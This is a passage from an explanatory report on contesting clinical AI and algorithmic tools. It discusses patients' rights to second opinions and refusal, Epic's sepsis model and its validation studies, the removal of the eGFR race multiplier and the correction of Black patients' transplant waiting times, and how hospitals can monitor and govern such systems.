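The paper focuses on national AI strategies, which are mostly advisory, and gives less attention to older privacy law. Ghana's Data Protection Act of 2012, for example, already let people demand that an organisation not make significant decisions about them solely by automated means. Such a right does little for patients who don't know that a chatbot has assessed them, or who have no clinic within reach.

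### A right to a second opinion

Ploug and Holm argue that every patient whose diagnosis involves AI should have a right to a second opinion, and that the health service should have to provide it. They base this on the right to protect oneself effectively against harm. AI will inevitably harm some patients through errors and bias, even if it performs as well as the average doctor. A second opinion would protect patients better than consent and refusal do, and they find no compelling reason against offering one.

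They prefer a second opinion to refusal partly because a second opinion can correct a mistake, while refusal only avoids the mistake's consequences. A patient who refuses AI also gives up its benefits. As those benefits grow, more patients may feel unable to refuse, and the right to refuse will lose its value.

Doctors make mistakes too, so this could be an argument for second opinions in general. Ploug and Holm reply that AI is a special case because a doctor can reconsider, while a model that does not change will give the same answer whenever it receives the same data. Automation bias adds to the problem, because a doctor who has come to rely on the system is no longer an independent check on it. These are good reasons, but the first applies only when the data stay the same, and a new photograph may change the model's answer.

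Ploug and Holm say the second opinion could also come from another AI system. This would be cheaper than a doctor and might be quick enough for emergencies, where patients today usually cannot get a second opinion. It works only if the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 5% of melanomas. If their errors are independent, the second will catch 95 of every 100 melanomas the first missed. If both learned from similar photographs with few examples of dark skin, the second might catch far fewer, and patients like Grace would gain least. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that researchers still have to work out what makes two systems independent enough.

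A cheap second opinion can also lead to expensive appointments. If 1,000 discharged patients asked for one and two of them had melanoma, a second system that catches 95% of melanomas but wrongly flags 30% of harmless moles would send about 300 people to a dermatologist to find those two. The cost would be much easier to justify if mainly patients with a particular reason, such as a growing mole, asked for a second opinion. A health service could encourage this by telling patients which changes to look for.

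At present, the right to a second opinion independent of the software is mostly a proposal. Patients in England can ask for a second opinion but have no legal right to one. Some insurers elsewhere must pay for second opinions on particular procedures, and Medicare covers them for non-emergency surgery. None of these arrangements guarantees that the second doctor has not seen the software's answer.

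### Refusing AI

Ploug and Holm also defend a patient's right to insist that a physician make the diagnosis and plan the treatment. They base this right partly on the bias and opacity of AI systems, and partly on patients' standing as citizens. They argue that patients may reasonably worry about what AI will do to medicine and society, and should be able to act on that worry when receiving care. They limit this political argument to concerns that are rational and that others could accept as public reasons.

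That limit is a problem because a hospital would have to judge whether each patient's objection was reasonable enough. Hospitals do not assess a Jehovah's Witness's theology before accepting a refusal of blood. It would be simpler to base the right on autonomy and limit it by its consequences, for example when refusal would seriously harm the patient or deprive others of care. Ploug and Holm (2021) accept a similar limit in *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, where they say contestation must be proportional to the burden it could place on others.

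Breast screening shows how much extra work opting out of AI might create. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, so a woman who opted out would require about 1.8 times as much reading as one who did not. If 10% of women opted out, the workload would be about 8% higher than if nobody did. A screening programme could probably absorb that, but if half opted out, the increase would be about 39%. Women who opted out would also give up a benefit, since AI-supported reading found more cancers in the trial.

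Patients should still be able to refuse AI, just as adults may decline treatments that would help them. But a hospital should explain to a woman considering this what she would give up, so that she understands the choice. Ploug and Holm go further and argue that if AI alone is likely to produce better outcomes, patients should have a right to be offered its diagnosis even when no doctor can explain it.

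In practice, patients may be unable to refuse the use of AI. Holm points out in *AI in medicine* that when AI is built into equipment, patients can lose the option of a diagnosis without it. Apollo checks for urgent findings while the patient is still in the brain scanner, and a hospital might have no easy way to switch it off for one person. Patients with capacity can generally refuse the scan, but that leaves them without a diagnosis. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions but gives no general right to care without AI.

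The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a commentary in which Ploug, Holm and others renewed the call for such rights. They want patients to be able to request an explanation, give or withdraw consent, seek a second opinion and refuse screening based on publicly available data. The right to refuse screening would matter to someone whose social media posts suggested an illness they had never discussed with a doctor.

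### Complaining

A patient who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to the hospital and then to an outside body. In England, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman handles unresolved complaints about NHS care, and the Information Commissioner's Office handles those about personal data. Since June 2026, UK organisations have had to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days. EU patients can complain to their national data protection authority.

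These bodies can require changes that an individual doctor cannot, but patients may wait a long time. The woman in SCHUFA complained in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. The CJEU ruled in her favour on Article 22 in December 2023 but left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

American patients can also use anti-discrimination law. A federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids healthcare organisations that receive federal funds from discriminating through tools that support decisions about care. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule covers simple formulas and flowcharts as well as AI, so, unlike California's new laws, it is not narrowed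 by a definition of AI.

A patient can complain to the Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department without hiring a lawyer. Evidence is hard to gather, however, because a patient seldom knows how the tool treated anyone else. The rule's specific duty also focuses on tools that use characteristics such as race as inputs, but a model can disadvantage a group without using them. For example, a skin cancer classifier may do badly on dark skin even if nobody entered the patient's race.

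### Suing

Lawsuits come last because they require the patient to have been harmed. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* explains that in an ordinary negligence claim the patient has to prove damage, fault and a causal link between them. If Grace turned out to have melanoma, she would have to show that it was detectable when the hospital discharged her and that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

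Her best claim might be that the hospital was careless in letting the assistant leave the skin type box blank, although NICE recommended a dermatologist's review for patients with her skin type. Her lawyer could argue this without proving why DERM classed the mole as benign. A patient whose hospital had followed every recommendation would have a much harder case, because a system can be wrong about someone without anyone having been negligent.

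Claims against manufacturers may become easier in the EU. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Patients must still prove that the software was defective and caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The new rules cover only products placed on the market after that date, so many systems already in hospitals will stay under the old rules. The Commission has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have helped patients with claims based on fault.

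In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors sided with the patient more often when a radiologist had dismissed a correct AI flag than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. A patient whose doctor and software made the same mistake may therefore have a weaker case. The patient is also less likely to discover the mistake, because the record will show that the doctor and the software agreed.

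## What did it take to reopen two embedded clinical tools?

A successful complaint or lawsuit usually settles one patient's case and leaves the software unchanged. Two tools that American hospitals had relied on for years did change after people challenged the tools themselves. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to much of the US hospital market, released a new version of a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals were using. Kidney specialists removed a multiplier for Black patients from the formula used to estimate kidney function, a tool that is arithmetic, not AI. Only the kidney patients received any redress for the years before the change.

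### A health system checks its own model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. The first version was a regression formula that calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's record. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, an operations committee chose 6.

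Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the scores with whether Michigan's own patients developed sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. At a score threshold of 6 or higher, the model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. It also flagged 6,128 of the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, so its specificity was 83%. In all, it flagged 18% of hospitalisations. The table scales these counts to 1,000 hospitalisations.

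| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only 22 of the 181 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

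Most of those 22 patients got timely antibiotics anyway. In the whole study, Wong and colleagues found that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. That is about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations, or one for every 38 flags.

The researchers also measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest across all thresholds. The model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported and 0.5 for chance. An AUROC of 0.63 means that a random patient with sepsis would score higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time. Several news stories misreported this as the model classifying 63% of patients correctly. At a threshold of 6, it classified about 80% correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93%, because only 7% of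 patients had sepsis.

Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, had seen the alerts on the ward. One patient with a lung disease was short of breath and had a fast heartbeat, so the software alerted staff to possible sepsis two or three times a day. Habib told MedCity News that the warnings distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient (*Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). To find the 44 missed cases per 1,000, someone had to go through the records of patients who had never set off an alert.

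### Epic's defence

Epic replied that the researchers "did not take into account the analysis and required fine tuning" needed before real use. It said that the model helped clinicians treat patients earlier and that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. It also cited a study at the University of Colorado's health system in which the model was more accurate than the early warning score already in use. Epic later complained to Pew Charitable Trusts that the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently and overlooked two published studies of the model (*Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*).

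The Colorado comparison is a reasonable defence, because a hospital has to choose among the tools that exist. The argument about tuning is weaker. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and many other institutions used 5 or 6. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at 6 and would have missed more. Changing the threshold could not have improved the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds. The first version's coefficients were also fixed, so a hospital could adjust when the alert fired and who received it, but could not retrain the model on its own patients.

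### What counts as sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so every study of a sepsis model needs a rule for deciding who had it and when it began. Epic had used hospital bills to identify cases and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the hospital probably never billed for it, and Epic's test would not have counted it as a miss. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but thought the definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

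*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the timing matters. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so the score may rise at 12:15. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at two o'clock, the model seems to have given almost two hours' warning, although its score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis. The study therefore tested the model's first version on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations with three stopping points.

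| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until then, or until a clinician first ordered tests or treatment for sepsis, if that came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the strictest test, the model did no better than chance. Part of the drop came from having less information early in a patient's stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less. So Epic's model seems to have depended partly on what clinicians had already decided to do.

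The same software can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the question. A hospital that wants to know whether an alert will give its staff new information needs the last row. A vendor can honestly report a figure like the one in the first row, and nobody could show the difference without detailed records of when staff placed each order.

Results from elsewhere were mixed. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, where the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The result most favorable to Epic came from a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts based on the model began. But the study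 identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the independent tests. The sepsis model averaged 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic responded that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

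### The second version

By then Epic had released a second version, in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on this version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. If that is right, the study did not start the revision, though it may have influenced it. The changes fit the criticism. Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and let hospitals train the model on their own records. Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first version, but the definition dates from 2016 and Epic released that version in 2018.

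In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new version and 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version also improved on the model's worst fault, keeping most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

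It has not ended the false alarms. Michigan's figures imply that in 1,000 encounters, the model would flag 25 of the 41 sepsis cases and raise 163 false alarms. That is about as many false alarms as in 2021, but the model would catch a much larger share of the sepsis cases. The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the later one included emergency patients. The later study also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria in their first hour without the blood count that the model needs.

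The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Performance also still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Its positive predictive value was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under Medicare's definition and 5.9% under the CDC's.

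Mass General Brigham ran the model silently, without showing clinicians the scores, before deciding whether to use it. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently at the four health systems in the 2026 study, but could not because the sites depended on the alerts for patient care. All four used the first version until they switched to the second. Michigan's data on the new version begin in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism.

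The sources do not explain why Michigan kept the old alerts so long, but hospitals have strong reasons to keep some sepsis alert. International guidelines recommend screening, and federal agencies judge hospitals on sepsis care. Upgrading also takes work that a small hospital might find hard to do. Mass General Brigham had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 encounters. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

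Criticism of the adult model has not settled whether Epic's other products are useful. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of Epic's separate pediatric model at eight emergency departments in New York. The model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its flags were correct. It caught 22% of cases among Black children, but that figure is uncertain because there were so few cases.

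### A multiplier for Black patients

Laboratories use the kidney formula to estimate the glomerular filtration rate, which indicates how well the kidneys filter blood, because the rate is difficult to measure directly. The formula calculates the estimate (eGFR) from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. In 1999, the developers of the first widely used equation also included race. They reasoned that Black people have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine. A later form of the equation raised Black patients' results by 21%, and an equation published in 2009 reduced the increase to 15.9%.

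This mattered most for transplants. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR is 20 or lower, and more waiting time means higher priority. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the formula gives 18 for both before the race adjustment. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's result is multiplied by 1.159, which raises it to 20.9, above the cutoff.

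A Black patient's result would reach 20 only when the figure calculated without race had fallen to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3. If the patient's kidney function was falling by 2 points a year, this would take about 16 months longer than for a white patient. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the average wait for a transplant at three to five years, so losing 16 months could make a large difference.

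Anyone with a calculator could have done this sum at any time. Some laboratory reports even gave two results, one for African Americans and one for everyone else. An African American patient could see from such a report that an otherwise identical white patient would have qualified. Huang and Grote consider this kind of counterfactual good grounds for a review. Yet the multiplier stayed in the standard equations for more than 20 years.

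### From criticism to a binding rule

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, which examined the multiplier's effect on transplant eligibility, sets out critics' main objections to it. Race is a social category and a poor substitute for biology. An average difference in muscle mass may not hold for a particular Black patient, especially one who is frail or has kidney disease. Records of race are also unreliable, because sometimes patients report their own race and sometimes staff judge it by appearance. The formula offered no clear answer for patients of mixed ancestry.

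By 2019, several US organisations were reconsidering the multiplier, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which spent ten months comparing 26 ways of estimating kidney function. It considered how closely each matched directly measured function, whether laboratories could adopt it and how it would affect patients' care. Patients, clinicians, trainees and members of the public gave testimony.

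*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) recalls that some specialists saw removing race from the equation as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. Others thought it was unscientific to divide patients into two races at all. Drug doses were also a concern. A lower eGFR gets a patient onto the transplant waiting list sooner, but it may also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a medicine that the kidneys clear. An estimate that is too high or too low can therefore harm someone, and the task force had to consider more than transplants. In 2021, it recommended an equation without race.

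Hospitals and laboratories could choose when to adopt the new equation, and Northwestern Medicine in Chicago did so in November 2021. But the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for US transplant programmes, could require it. On 27 July 2022, the network began prohibiting formulas that include race, according to national transplant registry dates given in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024). The ban corrected the calculation for new patients but, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out, did nothing for Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had started too late.

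### Giving back the waiting time

A second rule, in effect from 5 January 2023, dealt with those patients. Every transplant programme had until 3 January 2024 to tell everyone on its list about the change, find the Black patients the old formula had delayed, and apply for their waiting time to be corrected. The programme had to document that a patient's eGFR had been above 20 with the race multiplier and would have been 20 or lower without it. The network then moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of that result. Programmes still have to check newly listed patients.

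The rule put the work on the institutions, so patients did not have to know about the multiplier, suspect that it had affected them or file a complaint. At Northwestern, staff wrote to every patient on the list, manually searched the records of those listed as Black, and told each patient the outcome. The letters also told patients whom to contact if they thought the decision was wrong.

Khazanchi and colleagues measured the results in a March 2026 study. Transplant programmes had credited 21,119 Black candidates with extra time, a median of 1.7 years. Boston Medical Center, where some of the researchers work, reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The increase then levelled off. HealthDay (2026) describes the study as quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers compared rates before and after the policy and did not assign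 patients to it at random. An earlier analysis by Lyden and colleagues found no similar rise among comparable candidates who were not Black, which makes it less likely that something else raised the rate in 2023.

Kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list can move another down. ConsultantLive reports that Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in transplants from deceased donors for candidates who were not Black. This doesn't prove nobody waited longer. Any delays may have been spread too thinly over a large group to detect, or an increase in total transplants may have offset them. But the patients who moved up were getting waiting time that the same rules would have given them if they had been white, so it is hard to call this an unfair advantage.

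It is less clear whether the policy saved lives. Obayemi and colleagues say it undoubtedly did, since many people die within a few years of starting dialysis. That seems likely for some patients, but Lyden and colleagues found no difference in the trend in waiting-list deaths between Black and other candidates up to March 2024. Most of the patients with corrected waiting times had not yet had a transplant by then.

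### Patients whom the correction missed

At Northwestern, the registry identified 274 Black patients for the programme to review. Their outcomes show how much a remedy depends on old records.

| What happened | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 | 40% |
| No laboratory record that would qualify them | 104 | 38% |
| Had already left the list | 26 | 9% |
| Had already had a transplant | 26 | 9% |
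| Had died | 9 | 3% |

The 109 patients gained a total of 298 years, an average of 2.7 each. The median was lower, at 1.7 years, because a few patients gained far more than the rest, including one who gained 21 years. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney.

Some of the 104 patients without a qualifying record may never have lost any time. Others probably had a blood test that would have proved their case, but Northwestern could not see the results because the test was done at an emergency department, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory. Patients who received no time were more likely to have blood tests only from after they had started dialysis. Obayemi and colleagues note that people from ethnic minorities more often learn that they have kidney disease when they need emergency dialysis. Because such patients may have no earlier test, the remedy did the least for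 some people who had received very little care.

They suggest that programmes could employ people to help patients find old results, or give patients a script for calling laboratories. Programmes might also have to record what they did to help. Any of these would probably help more than another letter, since patients may not remember where they had a blood test ten years ago. Other transplant centres credited between 26% and 54% of the patients they reviewed. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings nationwide received a correction in the year after the policy began.

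The policy also could not reach people who never got onto a waiting list. A doctor who saw an eGFR of 21 may have put off referring a patient to a transplant programme, and that patient may have died or become too ill for surgery before 2023.

### A company's model and a public formula

| | Epic Sepsis Model | Race multiplier in eGFR |
|---|---|---|
| Who challenged it | Researchers at a health system that used it | Researchers, clinicians, trainees and patients, then two national kidney organisations |
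| Main evidence | Scores compared with patients' records | The formula itself, and studies of accuracy and delays |
| Who could change it | Epic for the model, each hospital for its threshold and use | Each laboratory for its reports, the transplant network for waiting lists |
| What changed | A new version in 2022, which hospitals could choose to adopt | A recommendation in 2021 and a binding rule in 2022 |
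| Patients already affected | No organised search or remedy appears in the published accounts | 21,119 credited with waiting time |

The race multiplier lasted more than two decades even though its formula was public, while the sepsis model faced a serious published challenge three years after its release. Clinicians could see the multiplier, but most had apparently stopped asking whether it should be there, as they had with body mass index. The sepsis model was opaque, but researchers at Michigan could still test it because they needed only its scores and their patients' outcomes.

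They did need access to both. Singh headed a committee on clinical AI at the university's health system and worked with colleagues who could extract the records. A patient whose sepsis the model had missed, or a nurse tired of false alarms, could not have done the study. Without such access, outsiders find a company's product much harder to contest than a printed formula, even if the company's customers can see how it works. The kidney patients who testified to the task force could discuss the multiplier on equal terms with the experts because everyone knew exactly what it did.

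Once the evidence was available, authority made a bigger difference than secrecy. The transplant network could give every programme the same rule and deadline. For sepsis, Epic could improve its model and the researchers could recommend local testing, but each health system decided whether to switch. That is partly why the first version was still running in more than 100 organisations four years after the Michigan study. Local choice has advantages, because the model's performance varies so much between hospitals that a single national threshold would be a mistake. But a rule could still have required every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

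Both tools also changed less than they might have. Hospitals replaced one sepsis model with another from the same company, and the four sites in the 2026 study changed nothing else about how they responded to alerts. Transplant programmes replaced one eGFR equation with another and kept the cut-off of 20. As with computer-aided detection in mammography, people reconsidered which tool to use but mostly did not reconsider whether care should depend on such a tool. Relying on such a tool may well be right for kidneys, because a transplant list needs some common rule for when waiting begins.

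The remedy for kidney patients was possible because the error was easy to correct. The multiplier always raised a Black patient's result, many of the old blood tests still existed, and a programme could recalculate the results in seconds. Patients had lost an earlier date on the waiting list, which the network had the power to restore. Michigan's researchers could likewise list the 1,709 hospitalisations in which the model missed sepsis. But for each one, somebody would have to work out whether staff had recognised the sepsis without the model, and if not, whether an alert would have led them to treat it sooner. A hospital cannot restore the hours a patient spent without antibiotics, but it could still review the worst of these cases and tell the patients or their families what it found, much as transplant programmes wrote to everyone on their lists.

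## How can a hospital keep an embedded system open to challenge?

Michigan's researchers could challenge the sepsis model because they had access to data that a nurse or patient with the same complaint usually lacks. While a system is being built and introduced, hospitals can plan how people will question it and get it changed. Design researchers call this contestability by design.

Hirsch and colleagues proposed contestability as a design principle in 2017, after working on software that assesses psychotherapists' sessions. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) points out that their version serves expert users, and the paper treats challenges by the people a decision affects as a separate design problem. A hospital has to solve both problems. A nurse can question a flag at the bedside, but a patient like Grace first needs to know whom to call. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping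 Our Tools*, add that besides good software, people need governance that lets them keep questioning a system over time.

If the hospital in Henderson had planned for objections like Hart's, he could have opened the sepsis flag to see which readings triggered it and whether the software had any record of the dialysis. He could have typed his objection on the same screen, and the software would have sent it to a named physician who had authority to change the fluid protocol and had to answer by a set date. Without that physician, his objection would have sat in hospital logs like millions of other overrides.

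### Testing, monitoring and expiry dates

Before launch, a hospital can test software silently on its own patients, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second sepsis model. The best argument for testing locally is that Michigan and Emory needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases.

Testing an alert gets harder after launch because staff act on it. If a patient gets early antibiotics because a nurse responded to a flag, and then never meets the criteria for sepsis, the flag counts as a false alarm even though it may have helped. A hospital can partly avoid this by introducing the alert on a few wards at a time and comparing those wards with the rest.

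A model's performance can also drift as patients, equipment or record-keeping change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis model because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Staff readily notice a flood of alerts, but they may not notice when a model gradually misses more patients. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), from a governance handbook for academic medical centres, calls deployment without a monitoring plan an experiment on unwitting subjects. By the time someone shuts a model off, the hospital rarely knows how long it had been underperforming.

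The comments staff write when they override the system can reveal some faults sooner than outcome figures. Vanderbilt's researchers showed that a language model can summarise thousands of these comments. A hospital could ask someone to read such a summary every month and group the objections by type of patient. Five comments about dialysis patients, for example, would point to a problem with the fluid protocol that an overall override rate would not reveal. But this method finds only the faults that staff notice, so the hospital still has to check patients the system never flagged.

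Hospitals could also let approvals expire, so that a system would stop unless a committee renewed it. The BioButton at UC Davis was a pilot, so somebody had to decide whether to keep it. An expiry date would force the same decision about systems that continue by default under open-ended approval. The argument for expiry dates rests more on common sense about defaults than on evidence, since the BioButton is only one case.

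Switching a system off is safe only if staff can still work without it. The NHS breast-screening programme already has readers assess sets of mammograms with known outcomes. Hospitals could use similar sets to check whether a reader's unaided judgement is getting worse, without depriving any patient of the software's benefit. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill doctors lose, and neither tested whether regular unaided practice prevents the loss.

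### Records of what the system knew

When doctors review a missed diagnosis, they ask what the team knew at each point and why it did or did not order a test. To ask the same questions about software, they need a record made at the time, because the patient's chart and the model may both have changed since.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, an experimental system for emergency and intensive care that keeps such records. At each step, a model answers a question by giving a probability for every available option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For example, the system orders a test when the probability for that test reaches 0.5. The log contains the question, the patient information used to answer it, the probabilities and the rule.

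One patient had abdominal pain after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the system put the probability of an inflamed gallbladder at 0.89 and of a blood clot in the lung at 0.05. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. The correct diagnosis was a clot. From the log, a reviewer can see that the first ranking made little sense for someone without a gallbladder and can identify which scan led the system to correct it.

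Reviewers can also remove a result and run the case again, which takes seconds. When Bao and colleagues left out two blood tests for pancreatitis, accuracy for patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points, but leaving out the imaging reports made no difference. In four cases, the system gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and the researchers traced each mistake to a single imaging report.

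Across 546 past admissions to a Boston hospital, Decision2Care was right 86.5% of the time, while agents built on language models, which give explanations as text, scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. Making a system auditable may therefore mean accepting somewhat lower accuracy than the best alternative, although one disease accounted for more than half of the gap. Bao and colleagues have not tested Decision2Care in live care. Its log can show a reviewer which result changed the output, but when a clinician makes the final decision, the reviewer also needs to know whether the clinician relied on that output, which the log cannot show.

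For most embedded systems, a hospital could do something simpler and store, for each output, the model's version, the inputs, the score, the threshold, what appeared on the screen and what the clinician did next. In Grace's case, this record would at least establish which version of DERM had assessed her mole.

### A trigger for reviewing a sepsis alert

A hypothetical hospital admits 2,000 patients a month, of whom 100 develop sepsis. In silent testing, its sepsis alert flagged 60 of the 100 before clinicians had acted and raised 240 false alarms, giving a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 20%. Before launch, the hospital agrees on four triggers for a review.

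| Trigger | Data needed | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| The alert catches fewer than half of sepsis cases in a month | Outcomes for all patients, including those never flagged, and the time clinicians first acted | Committee meets within a week |
| Fewer than 15% of flags in a month are correct | The same outcomes, matched to flags | Committee meets within a week |
| Three staff object within 30 days about the same type of patient | Override comments and reports from the wards | A named physician reviews the protocol for those patients |
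| The alert may have contributed to serious harm | An incident report and the stored record of the output | The senior doctor or nurse on duty may pause the alert |

The two numerical triggers are set low enough that chance alone would rarely set them off. If the alert still worked as well as it had in testing, sensitivity would fall below 50% in about 2% of months, and the share of correct flags would fall below 15% in about 1%. If true sensitivity dropped to 45%, the sensitivity trigger would go off in about 82% of months, so the hospital would probably find out quickly. A drop to 55% would set it off in only about 13% of months, so the committee should also check yearly totals.

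The committee includes an analyst, a patient representative, and nurses and doctors who respond to the alert. The manufacturer can give evidence but has no vote. Within 14 days, the committee must keep, change, restrict or switch off the alert and publish its reasons to staff. If it misses the deadline, the alert is switched off by default.

While the alert is off, nurses calculate a simple warning score from vital signs every four hours, and doctors re-examine any patient who had an active flag. The model keeps running silently so the committee can see which patients it would have flagged. A notice replaces the model's score on the screen, because staff might otherwise take a missing flag to mean a patient is doing well.

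A pause could hurt patients. At Michigan, 22% of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. If the same share applied here, about 13 patients a month might be treated sooner because of a flag, and a two-week pause would leave about six such patients without one. The simple score would catch some of the six, but probably not all. A hospital should therefore prefer the narrowest change that fixes the problem. If the objections were all about dialysis patients, it could keep the alert and remove the automatic instruction to give those patients fluids.

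### What American bodies ask of hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It recommends that hospitals put someone with technical expertise in charge of AI, keep their boards informed and monitor tools more often the closer they are to decisions about patients. Under the guidance, hospitals should also ask vendors how they tested a tool and for which populations, and agree in advance who will monitor it. They should treat harm involving AI like any other safety incident and report it confidentially to an independent organisation.

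The guidance sets no re-approval dates and no criteria for switching a system off, so a hospital could follow all of it and never have to decide again whether to keep a system it had approved.

In June 2026, the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certification based on this work. It assesses how a hospital governs AI and does not certify individual products. CHAI had published more detailed playbooks the week before. They cover managing a tool throughout its life and dealing with outside suppliers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

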